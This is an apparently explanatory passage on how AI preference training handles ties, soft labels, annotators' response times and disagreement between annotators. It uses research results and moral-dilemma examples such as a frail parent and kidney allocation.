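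The same issue affects a proof in Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. They show that if people's answers follow the Rao–Kupper formula, but the designers make everyone choose, a Bradley–Terry model will underestimate how strong the preferences are. With ν at 3, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.77. The underestimate cannot exceed ln((1 + ν²)/2ν), which is 0.51 here.

The proof assumes that people who would have declared a tie pick at random. If they instead act on the slight difference they perceive, their forced choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the gap doesn't shrink. In the kidney study, people who would have flipped a coin if allowed leaned towards the patient the majority favoured, so they were not simply picking at random. The better reason to offer a tie is that it shows which answers the annotator would have given only reluctantly.

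### Ties in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. It takes the formula that Raheja and Pochhi restate for the end point of RLHF, which turns scores into probabilities, and uses it backwards to work out what scores the model's current behaviour implies:

d = penalty strength × [log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))]

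Here p is the probability the model now gives a reply, and p₀ is the probability it gave before training. Ordinary DPO puts d into the Bradley–Terry loss, while Chen and colleagues put it into the Rao–Kupper or Davidson loss. A tie then pulls d towards zero, where the relative odds of the two replies are the same as before training.

Most developers had left such pairs out. Chen and colleagues quote Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, for which Meta kept a pair only if the annotator had called one response "significantly better or better". To test the effect of including the omitted pairs, Chen and colleagues ran experiments on translation from Chinese and French into English and on summarization.

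A language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a pair with a clear winner, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, the researchers took an existing set of human comparisons, trained a model on all of them, and treated the pair that the model rated closest for each prompt as tied.

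Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations and summaries worse at nearly every level of drift from the starting model. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions, trained on the same pairs, did about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the starting model. They were also better at recognizing ties. On new translation pairs, half of them tied, a model trained by ordinary DPO on clear pairs identified 87 per cent of the clear pairs but only 33 per cent of the ties. The Rao–Kupper version identified 75 per cent of the clear pairs and 72 per cent of the ties.

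No human annotator marked these pairs as ties. Chen and colleagues knew of no substantial preference dataset with annotated ties, which they attribute partly to annotation guidelines that usually rule ties out. Ordinary DPO was also trained with the marginally higher-scoring version in each tied pair marked as the winner, rather than with a label of one half. The experiments therefore show that treating near-ties as clear wins is harmful, but not that the ordinary loss is unsuited to ties in general.

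Liu, Ge and Zhu had no ties labelled by people either. They asked two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, to find pairs of equally good responses in a public dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons. Llama found 847 ties and Qwen found 3,553. Training with the Rao–Kupper loss did better as the share of ties in the training data grew, though less clearly when Qwen had labelled them. The fourfold difference between the two models' counts suggests that "tie" has no fixed meaning, even for questions much easier than the one about the frail parent.

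### Ties that people declared

The following year, for *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired professional annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of AI-generated clips on visual quality, motion and match to the description, allowing ties on each. They then trained one reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss and another with the Rao–Kupper loss. On test pairs with a clear winner, the two models' accuracy was within about a percentage point. When the test included ties, Rao–Kupper raised accuracy from 52 to 61 per cent on visual quality and from 59 to 65 per cent on motion, but hardly improved it on match to the description. Video developers still use the Rao–Kupper loss, for example in *Reward Lightning* (2026).

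The evidence on half-votes is mixed. *RENEW* allows a label of 0.5 but leaves ties out by default, after a test on simulated ties showed that the choice made a small and inconsistent difference. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, got better videos from labels of 0.5 than from a Rao–Kupper loss. Their annotators marked each video as pass or fail, and the researchers made ties by pairing two passing videos. But they also trained the Rao–Kupper version on 150,000 pairs of failed videos labelled as ties, so the two versions differed in data as well as loss.

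Their reason for excluding pairs of failures, that two clips can both fail while one is much worse than the other, applies well beyond video. Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, has separate buttons for "Tie" and "Tie (both bad)". *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) adapts the Rao–Kupper formula to use both kinds of tie. It adds an imaginary bad chatbot with a score of zero and gives "both bad" a higher probability when both real chatbots score low. The "both bad" button records one reason for declining to choose, but a visitor torn between two good answers still has to press the same button as one who sees no difference.

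Ties in Chatbot Arena mostly behave as the formulas assume. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that a typical pair of chatbots tied in 11.4 per cent of votes, and closely matched pairs in 21.1 per cent. These are averages over many ordinary requests, so they do little to explain why someone declares a tie on a moral question.

### Graded answers and soft labels

Annotators can also express doubt by choosing a side weakly. A form might ask whether A is slightly or significantly better, or how confident the annotator is. The simplest treatment is to drop the weak answers, as Meta did for Llama 3. Another is to subtract a margin from the score gap before computing the loss, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. The model then has to separate the scores further before the loss becomes small. Chen and colleagues point out that such a margin has much the same effect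 as Rao and Kupper's threshold.

A soft label replaces the usual target of 1 for the chosen reply with a fraction q, such as 0.6. The loss becomes

loss = −q × log P(A over B) − (1 − q) × log P(B over A)

and is lowest when the model gives A a probability of exactly q. A label of 0.6 therefore aims for a gap of 0.41, and a label of 0.9 for a gap of 2.2. With a label of 1, a wider gap always lowers the loss. Margins share that feature, so only a soft label pulls the scores back together if the model is already more confident than the annotator. In DPO with a penalty strength of 0.1, a label of 0.6 would at the optimum multiply the starting odds of A over B by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. This is a large effect for an annotator who was barely on A's side, but a label of 1 would set no limit at all.

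A soft label of 0.5 and a tie both push the scores toward equality, but with different strengths. If A currently leads by 1, the gradient pulling the scores together is 0.23 for a label of 0.5. With Chen and colleagues' settings, it is 0.37 for a Rao–Kupper tie and 0.12 for a Davidson tie. A Bradley–Terry model trained on labels of 0.5 also predicts that the annotator will click A half the time and B half the time, while a tie-aware model predicts that many people will decline to choose.

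Suppose 100 annotators are torn between replies A and B, and all declare a tie. On another question, 50 annotators are certain of A and 50 are certain of B. The average label is 0.5 in both cases. A tie-aware formula can distinguish the cases if its tie parameter ν can vary by question, because everyone declares a tie in the first case and no one does in the second, but it still gives A and B equal scores in both. With either method, the results for the 100 ties would be the same if the annotators were indifferent or found the replies incomparable.

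A label of 0.6 is just as ambiguous. The annotator may mean that A is a little better, that they would choose A six times in ten, or that there is a 0.6 chance that A is the right reply. Under moral uncertainty, these can favour different replies. Suppose an annotator has credence 0.6 in welfare, which favours A, and 0.4 in autonomy, which favours B. They are 60 per cent confident that A is better, but will still choose B if they maximize expected choiceworthiness and think twice as much is at stake on autonomy. A designer who asks "How sure are you that A is better?" and uses the answer as a soft label will train the system towards the reply this annotator would reject.

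### Checking stated confidence

Soft labels also require the annotator's numbers to be accurate. People's confidence is calibrated if about 70 per cent of the answers they call 70 per cent certain turn out to be right. Designers can check this on factual questions by looking up the answers. They can't look up the right answer in the case of the frail parent, so they have to check confidence against something else, such as whether the annotator gives the same answer when asked again.

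The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* allow a small check of this kind. Participants stood by 74 per cent of their "much better" answers and 59 per cent of their "slightly better" ones. If someone picks one reply with a fixed probability p each time, two answers will match with probability p² + (1 − p)². The two rates correspond to p values of about 0.85 and 0.71. A designer could use those figures as the soft labels for "much better" and "slightly better" instead of guessing. These figures come from too few answers to use for moral questions, but the same method would work for them.

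If annotators say they are 90 per cent sure but would repeat their choice only 70 per cent of the time, the label of 0.9 produces a gap of 2.2 when it should be 0.85. Annotators may give poor numbers on moral questions, since participants in the kidney interviews couldn't give precise weights and Theisen warns against asking for percentages. It might work better to ask annotators how likely they are to give the same answer next week, which they can understand without any theory of moral truth, and then repeat the original question a week later. Even a perfect result would show only that annotators can predict their own answers, not that they have good grounds for them.

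### Undecided people and decisive models

None of these methods teaches a chatbot to say that it is unsure. A tie between replies A and B affects how likely the chatbot is to write A rather than B, but both replies may be confident. The chatbot would learn to express doubt only if annotators saw replies that express it and preferred them.

Language models have tended to be more decisive than people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put questions from McElfresh and colleagues' kidney study to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. These models all came out in 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. When the models had to pick a patient, they chose the less popular one in 0.2 to 6 per cent of their answers, depending on the model, compared with 17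 per cent for people. When they could flip a coin instead, they rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped most often, but still much less than people.

The researchers then replaced the coin flip with other ways of not choosing, such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The wording had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare. A single model arguably resembles one person more than a crowd, so we shouldn't expect its answers to vary as a population's do. This is a fair objection to comparing how often models and people chose the less popular patient, but it is weaker for coin flips, because individual people flip coins too.

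Dickerson and colleagues next tried to teach models indecision directly. They fine-tuned four smaller models, with between 4 and 27 billion parameters, on 3,960 examples, 30 answers from each of 132 people, and tested them on each person's other ten answers. None of the models had expressed indecision before fine-tuning, but all of them did so afterwards in a substantial share of their answers. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, improved from predicting 45 per cent of people's answers to 66 per cent, about as well as a simple neural network trained only on the kidney data.

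The models had learned to flip coins but not when to do so. In more than 60 per cent of the cases where they answered that they were undecided, the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person was undecided. If people flipped a coin about 30 per cent of the time, as in the first kidney study, then 70 per cent of the coin flips by a model that flipped at random would be in cases where the person had made a choice. The fine-tuned models may therefore have been only slightly better than chance. However, people differ in how readily they flip, and the description of two patients doesn't reveal who is answering, so even an ideal model would often miss. A fairer test would check whether people flip a coin in about 40 per cent of the cases where a model gives a coin flip a 40 per cent probability. Dickerson and colleagues suggest training models to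 match the whole distribution of human choices.

Tests of newer models have mostly measured instead how much a model's answers vary when researchers repeat or reword a question. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models 680 ambiguous scenarios, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die, and found that most models were uncertain by this measure. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) finds that GPT-5.1 and other recent models nearly always choose the same action in a given scenario, while older ones such as Llama 2 wavered more. The paper suggests that preference training is the likely cause, because such training penalizes non-committal answers. This is consistent with how RLHF can turn a modest majority into near-certainty, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the many other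 differences between old and new models.

A tie-aware formula doesn't prevent this. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained Google's Gemma 4 4B to argue about dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments at a time and judged every pair twice, once in each order. The researchers recorded a tie when its verdict changed with the order, then used the Rao–Kupper formula to turn the results into scores. After training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 6.6 per cent of Scherrer and colleagues' ambiguous scenarios, down from 14.3 per cent. On posts asking for everyday advice, the share of indirect, hedged answers fell from 25.5 to 6.2 per cent.

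The model's judgement did not improve to match. It sided with the person telling the story about as often as before, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that the reward favoured words such as "must" and "should" more than any other stylistic feature they measured. The ties had kept unreliable verdicts from counting as wins, but the winning arguments were those that sounded confident.

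## Response time as a measure of hesitation

An annotator who struggles to choose between two replies about a frail parent may have no way to report this on the form, or may not report it. But a computer can easily record how long they took to choose. Several recent methods use this time to estimate how strongly a person prefers one option to the other. They mostly rely on a model from psychology in which people take longer to choose when the options are close in value.

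### How the drift-diffusion model works

The drift-diffusion model represents a decision as a running tally of evidence that starts at zero. The tally rises when the evidence favours reply A and falls when it favours reply B. On average it moves at a constant rate μ, called the drift, which equals A's value minus B's. Random fluctuations also push it up and down. The person chooses A if the tally reaches an upper boundary at +a, and B if it reaches a lower boundary at −a. The response time is the time the tally takes to reach a boundary, plus non-decision time for reading the options and pressing a button.

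The distance a represents caution, since a person with distant boundaries needs more evidence before answering. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the probability of each choice as

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−2aμ))

If we code A as +1 and B as −1, the average choice is the probability of A minus the probability of B, which works out as

average choice = tanh(aμ)

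where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The average time follows from a short argument. The tally always ends at +a or −a, so its average final position is a times the average choice. The random fluctuations cancel out on average, so the same position is also μ times the average time. Therefore

average time = (a/μ) × tanh(aμ)

average choice / average time = μ/a

If the options are equally good, μ is zero and the average time is a². The table sets a at 1 and leaves out non-decision time.

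| | Hard comparison (μ = 0.2) | Easy comparison (μ = 2) | Very easy comparison (μ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing A | 60% | 98% | 99.97% |
| Average choice | 0.197 | 0.964 | 0.999 |
| Average time | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Average choice / average time | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |

If one unit of time is ten seconds, the hard comparison takes about ten seconds and the easy one about five.

Without response times, only the formula for P(A over B) can be used, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a rationality coefficient β of 2a. A more cautious person therefore looks like a more reliable one.

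### What the times add

People nearly always pick A in both the easy comparison and the very easy one, so their choices alone hardly distinguish the two. But their average response time is half as long in the very easy comparison, which shows that the gap between the options is larger there.

Response times can also separate a person's caution from their values, which comparisons alone can't do. Suppose two annotators both choose A 60 per cent of the time, but one takes four times as long to decide. In this model, the slower annotator sees half as large a gap between the replies and has boundaries twice as far apart. This assumes that random fluctuations are equally strong in both people.

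Response times are much less useful for close calls. As μ falls from 0.5 to zero, the average time rises by only 8 per cent, and individual times vary widely around the average. The formulas of Sawarni and colleagues imply that, for a single pair with a gap of 2, a method using choices alone would need about seven times as many answers to match the precision of their method, but only about 3 per cent more with a gap of 0.2. An annotator's long hesitation shows that the replies are close but gives little information about how close, so methods based on this model learn mainly from people who answer quickly.

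### Learning from choices and times

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, turn the ratio of choice to time into a loss function:

loss = time × gap²/2 − choice × gap

For any pair, the average loss is lowest when the gap equals the average choice divided by the average time. The method was tested on data from an earlier experiment in which people chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum later. After training on 100 of a person's choices, it mispredicted 6 per cent of the other 40, fewer than a model trained on choices alone. Its estimates of people's patience were also higher than those based on choices alone.

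Sawarni and colleagues address a practical problem with the ratio. Annotators usually see each pair only once, so a system has to predict the average time from the content of the pair, and any error in that prediction distorts the estimated gap. Their loss includes a correction based on the actual time and a rough first estimate of the gap:

loss = (choice − (time − predicted time) × rough gap − gap × predicted time)²

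Suppose the true gap is 2 and the predicted time is 10 per cent too long. Without the correction, the estimated gap is 1.82. With the correction and a rough first estimate of 1.8, it is 1.98. Errors in the two preliminary estimates affect the result only when multiplied together or squared, so their effect is small if both estimates are reasonably good.

All the response times in the experiments were simulated. The most realistic test used pictures from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 AI-generated images, with an existing reward model's scores as the true values. The drift-diffusion model then generated both the choices and the times. Training on both choices and times gave lower error than training on choices alone, but this doesn't show that real people's times follow the model.

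*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that, within a group of similar comparisons, a quicker answer indicates a stronger preference. The method sorts each annotator's answers from fastest to slowest, then trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. Comparing annotators only with themselves prevents a naturally slow annotator from looking indifferent. If a group contains just one answer, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

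With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched a Bradley–Terry model using 61 to 83 per cent as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot replies, and the recorded times did not help. They suggest this is because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference and justify it, which added to the recorded time. The same method improved accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points when it ranked comparisons by how far four annotators agreed instead of by response time.

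In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) use response times to help a model adapt to new people from a few examples, without retraining. They tested it on 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, and grouped some of them as a new type that the model hadn't seen. After 16 examples, the model predicted 70.5 per cent of the new group's choices with response times and 63.1 per cent without them. With four examples, response times improved accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

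### Recovering an average from anonymous annotators

Response times might also help when annotators disagree. Suppose 70 out of 100 annotators mildly prefer A, with a drift of 1 towards A, and the other 30 strongly prefer B, with a drift of 3 towards B. If all have boundaries at ±1, annotators choose A 62 per cent of the time. But the average drift towards A is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so B has the higher average value.

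A Bradley–Terry model trained on these answers would favour A. So would the ratio of average choice to average time, because averaging across people first mixes the quick answers with the slow ones. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) solves this by converting each individual time into a weight. The paper proves that the average of every choice multiplied by its weight approaches the true average drift, even if each annotator answers only once and anonymously. The method also estimates the boundary from the times.

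They tested the method with simulated people and with real response times from 98 participants in the money experiment. The target was the average of preferences fitted separately to each participant. On a measure where 1 means the estimated preferences point in exactly the right direction, their method reached 0.998, while choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The gain was real but small, on data where choices alone already did very well.

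The method weights fast answers heavily. With boundaries at ±1, an answer that takes 0.1 units of time counts about nine times as much as one that takes 0.5, and an answer that takes 2 units counts for almost nothing. An annotator who clicks without reading could therefore look like someone with very intense values. The method also assumes that everyone is equally cautious, which Echenique and colleagues acknowledge may be false. If people differ in caution, a careful annotator who agonizes over the frail parent will have less influence than an impulsive one who cares no more about the outcome.

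| Method | Simulated times | Real human times |
|---|---|---|
| Echenique and colleagues (2025) | – | Money now or later: 6% of choices mispredicted |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Lower error than choices alone | None |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Same performance with 61–83% of the data | Chatbot replies: no gain |
| Sun and colleagues | Accuracy on new people rose from 69% to 88% with GPT-2 | Food: accuracy on new people rose from 63% to 71% |
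| Echenique and colleagues (2026) | Error kept falling where choices alone levelled off | Money now or later: 0.998 against 0.993–0.994 |

The successes with real times involved money and food, and none of these tests asked people to settle a moral conflict.

### Where moral choices fit the model

The best evidence that the model works for moral judgements comes from *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* (Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues, 2026). Participants first rated pictures by how severe a moral violation each one showed, then saw them in pairs and chose the worse violation. When a person's own ratings of the two pictures were close, they answered more slowly and contradicted their ratings more often. Of four versions of the drift-diffusion model, the best had fixed boundaries and a drift that depended on the difference between the ratings.

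The same people also judged which picture covered more of the screen, and the same version of the model fitted best. People who were cautious in judging size tended to be cautious in moral judgments too (correlation 0.54). A designer could therefore learn something about an annotator's moral caution from non-moral questions, though not enough to predict one person's caution reliably.

This task is much simpler than choosing between the replies about the frail parent. Participants rated every picture on a single scale of severity, so a small difference between two pictures' ratings meant that the pictures were close in severity. Participants didn't have to weigh one moral consideration against another.

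Sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save others, come closer to that. Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, gave students 20 dilemmas, most of this kind. Each story scrolled up the screen at a controlled pace, and timing started when the question appeared. The published averages for students without a time limit fit the model fairly well. The more evenly the students split on a dilemma, the longer they took to answer, with a correlation of about 0.73 across the 20 dilemmas.

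But some dilemmas with the same split took very different times:

| Dilemma | Answered "yes" | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant | 5% | 2.8 seconds |
| Footbridge | 15% | 3.1 seconds |
| Modified lifeboat | 67% | 3.7 seconds |
| Donation | 67% | 7.6 seconds |
| Cancer toddler | 52% | 7.4 seconds |

If we treat the students as interchangeable, we can use the model to explain the difference between the lifeboat and donation dilemmas only by assuming that they were more cautious about donation or took longer to read that question. Alternatively, most students may have been sure about the lifeboat but disagreed with each other, while many were individually torn about donation. If so, response times would reflect individual hesitation that the 67 per cent figure doesn't measure. We can't tell which explanation is right from Cummins and Cummins's averages.

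### Other reasons for being slow

An annotator might be slow because two large considerations conflict, rather than because the replies differ little in value. Suppose reply A is slightly clearer than B and otherwise identical, which gives a drift of 0.2. Now suppose the annotator has credence 0.6 in welfare, which puts A ahead by 1, and 0.4 in autonomy, which puts B ahead by 1. If the drift follows expected choiceworthiness, it is again 0.2. The model predicts the same choices and response times in both cases, although only the second involves moral uncertainty. Conflict can also make people decline to choose, as in one of the explanations for coin flips, but the basic model allows only two answers.

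Conflict doesn't always slow people down. In the footbridge dilemma, someone must push a man to his death to save five others. There are strong reasons on both sides, yet the students answered in about three seconds. In Cummins and Cummins's table, people took 4.1 seconds on average to answer dilemmas that involved using personal force to harm someone intentionally, and 6.1 seconds to answer those that involved neither personal force nor intended harm. In later experiments, participants in *Pulling the lever in a hurry* answered footbridge-type dilemmas about 1.2 seconds faster than trolley-type ones, where the death is a side effect of saving the others. A person may settle a serious conflict quickly by applying a firm rule, so a fast answer doesn't prove that the choice sacrificed nothing of value.

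Response time also depends on which answer a person gives. In *Action Modulates the Conscious Reasoning Process of Moral Judgment*, participants took 6.6 seconds on average to say "yes" to doing harm and 2.9 seconds to say "no". The basic drift-diffusion model predicts equal average times for the two answers if one person faces the same question repeatedly. The difference may have arisen because "yes" answers came mainly from closer dilemmas, but people may also need more evidence before they endorse harming someone. An annotator like this could be slow to choose reply A even if they are confident that overriding the parent's wishes is right.

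Andrejević, White and colleagues (2022), in *Response time modelling reveals evidence for multiple, distinct sources*, tried to separate some of these causes. Participants judged how well or badly someone had behaved in sharing $10 with another person. They were slower to judge stingy behaviour, and slower when they knew they would soon learn whether the recipient deserved the money. In the fitted model, the slowness about stinginess came from changes in the drift and in the tally's starting point, which favoured "good" over "bad". The slowness when expecting information came from wider boundaries. A system that treated all this slowness as a sign that the options were close in value would be wrong about the people who were slow because they expected more information.

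Practice also affects response time. Participants in *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices* answered moral dilemmas faster in a second session. In *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, people who made many choices about harming one person to save others averaged 1.21 seconds per choice, about the same as for choices about money. A quick answer late in a long session may therefore reflect routine rather than conviction.

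Reading time is probably the biggest problem with using response time to measure hesitation over chatbot replies. If two replies take a minute to read and reading time varies by 10 per cent, that adds six seconds of variation, more than the five-second difference between the hard and easy comparisons in the earlier example. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat non-decision time as constant for pictures, but that it may depend on the content of a text.

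### Measurements that would separate the causes

A designer could measure reading time separately by asking annotators to press a key when they have read both replies, and only then showing the question. But people can start deciding while they read, so this wouldn't fully separate the two times. The students in Cummins and Cummins's study may have done so, since some of their average times were short for questions that averaged about 22 words. Varying the question would help, because annotators who don't know whether they'll be asked which reply is kinder, clearer or morally better can't settle on an answer before they see the question.

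Repeating questions would help distinguish a cautious annotator from a close choice. For example, an annotator with boundaries at ±1 and a drift of 0.5 would choose A 73 per cent of the time. Moving the boundaries to ±1.5 doubles the average time and raises A's share to 82 per cent. Reducing the drift to 0.2 instead makes the annotator only slightly slower and lowers A's share to 60 per cent. So a person who is much slower but more consistent is probably being careful.

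Repeats can't distinguish two similar replies from a balanced conflict, because both can produce the same drift. To tell them apart, the annotator would have to rate the replies on each consideration separately, such as how much better A is for the parent's safety and how much better B is for the parent's independence. Small differences on both would indicate that the replies are close, and large differences in opposite directions would indicate a conflict. The ratings would still not show whether the annotator is unsure which consideration matters more or simply values both.

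Researchers could test for a dislike of deciding by asking some annotators which reply is better and others which reply the chatbot should send to the family. If the second group is slower but makes the same choices just as consistently, the extra time probably reflects the responsibility of deciding rather than a smaller difference in value between the replies.

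## Disagreement between annotators

Repeated questions and response times examine one person at a time. Most preference data allow neither, because they contain a single answer from each of a few people. Disagreement between those answers is then the only visible sign of moral uncertainty. If 60 per cent of annotators choose reply A about the frail parent and 40 per cent choose reply B, the designers have to decide what the split means before they train on it.

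### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreement in two large collections of comparisons between chatbot replies. The researchers obtained the annotators' individual answers; the collections' creators had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies, each compared by four annotators, who could declare a tie or say that one reply was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the researchers treated the difference between two scores as a preference.

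"Diverging Preferences" counted a pair of replies as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless all their preferences were slight. By this measure, annotators diverged on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, so developers who trained on it saw less disagreement than the annotators expressed.

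To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 38% | 44% |
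| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Vague prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of what the chatbot can do | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from people's differing tastes and readings of the prompt, rather than from mistakes. This is good evidence against treating disagreement as random error, but we can learn little from it about moral uncertainty. For example, someone who prefers a 53-word answer to a 356-word one on whether to give a gold or silver necklace isn't torn between moral views.

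Disagreements over refusals and safety come closer to moral disagreement. One prompt in MultiPref asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One reply said that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other listed some methods. Another prompt asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, which one reply refused and the other supplied. Annotators who disagree about these replies may well disagree about harm, or about how far a chatbot should police its users. Some of the disagreement is still probably about tone, especially when both replies refuse. These cases are nearly absent from HelpSteer2, so how often they appear depends heavily on which prompts a dataset's designers chose.

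Many developers use a language model as a judge to compare replies, which can hide disagreement between annotators. When human annotators had split over whether to comply or refuse, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked the complying reply 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent. They also searched WildBench, a benchmark that scores chatbots with such a judge, for the 50 prompts most likely to divide people. On 21 of them, some chatbots had complied and others had refused, and the benchmark's judge always scored the complying reply higher.

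Annotators also disagree a great deal when the task is explicitly about morality. In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) studied datasets in which people labelled the moral concerns or values that a text expresses, such as care, fairness or loyalty. More than half of the tweets in a collection of 35,000 showed medium to high disagreement. Features of the text, such as its complexity, emotion and irony, explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in disagreement for tweets, 10 per cent for Reddit posts and 3 per cent for arguments. The rest could come from the annotators' own values or from noise, but the datasets contain no information about the annotators that would help to distinguish the two. Recognizing that a tweet appeals to loyalty is also a different task from deciding whether loyalty should take priority over other values.

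### A split population or torn individuals

Suppose 100 annotators compare the two replies about the frail parent, A and B. In a firm population, 60 people are certain that A is better and always choose it, while 40 are certain that B is better and always choose that. In a torn population, all 100 people are unsure, and each picks A with probability 0.6. If we ask everyone once, about 60 per cent of the answers favour A in either case.

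Collecting more labels for each pair doesn't help distinguish people with firm views from people who are torn if every label comes from a different person. Suppose 60 per cent of a large population firmly prefer one response and 40 per cent firmly prefer the other. Four people drawn at random will be unanimous about 16 per cent of the time (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴). The same is true if everyone is torn and picks the first response with 60 per cent probability. Three-to-one and two-to-two splits are also as common in one population as in the other. We therefore can't tell from the four answers per pair in MultiPref which kind of population produced them.

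Asking the same people twice does. Everyone in the firm population repeats their answer, whereas a torn annotator does so only 52 per cent of the time. Real populations can lie anywhere in between, as the repeated kidney questions showed. If p is one person's probability of choosing A, and m is the average of p across people, then

share who repeat their answer = m² + (1 − m)² + 2 × (variance of p across people)

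When m is 0.6, the first two terms add up to 0.52. Everyone in the torn population is alike, so the variance is zero and the repeat rate is 52 per cent. In the firm population the variance is 0.24, which raises the repeat rate to 100 per cent. A population with a repeat rate of 76 per cent would be exactly halfway between the two.

Asking annotators the same question more than once measures how consistent they are, which isn't quite the same as how certain they are. An annotator who weighs welfare against autonomy and narrowly favours the same option each time will look as consistent as someone who has never doubted the answer. Response times might reveal some of that hesitation.

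### Hidden context

Ordinary reward models don't try to separate disagreement between people with firm views from one person's uncertainty. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what such models learn. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they were following, the day of the week or a passing error. This includes both the fixed convictions that divide a population and the shifting attention of a torn annotator, so the same mathematics applies to both.

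With unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry model provably ranks replies by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other replies, so it reflects how often people prefer the reply but not how much they care.

They illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is a minor nuisance to 80 per cent of users, with a value of −1 unit each, and is worth 10 units to each of the other 20 per cent. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, but users prefer the response without it in four comparisons out of five, so the reward model gives that response the higher score.

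A Borda count also depends on which other replies happen to be in the data. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show this with two equally large groups of people who follow the Bradley–Terry formula:

| | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Reply Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Reply Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

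People choose X and Y almost equally often when they compare the two directly, but they choose X over Z slightly more often than they choose Y over Z, so adding comparisons with Z raises X relative to Y. Training ranks Y above X if Z makes up 2 per cent of the replies in the data, but X above Y if Z makes up 4 per cent, although nobody's values have changed. Shirali and colleagues then estimated values from the answers to 1,519 American survey questions. For 20 per cent of the questions, some change in the mix of options would have changed the ranking.

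### Scores with a spread

Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model did not give two replies nearly equal scores when annotators disagreed about which was better. They had trained it on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5. Its predictions for the two replies differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on a winner and by 0.86 when most of them saw a tie. When annotators diverged, the average difference was 1.22, and it rose to 1.34 when they significantly preferred opposite replies.

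Distributional reward models address this by giving every reply a range of possible scores. In one version from Siththaranjan and colleagues, who introduced the approach, the model predicts an average score and a spread for each reply, and

P(A over B) = Φ(difference between the averages / √(A's spread² + B's spread²))

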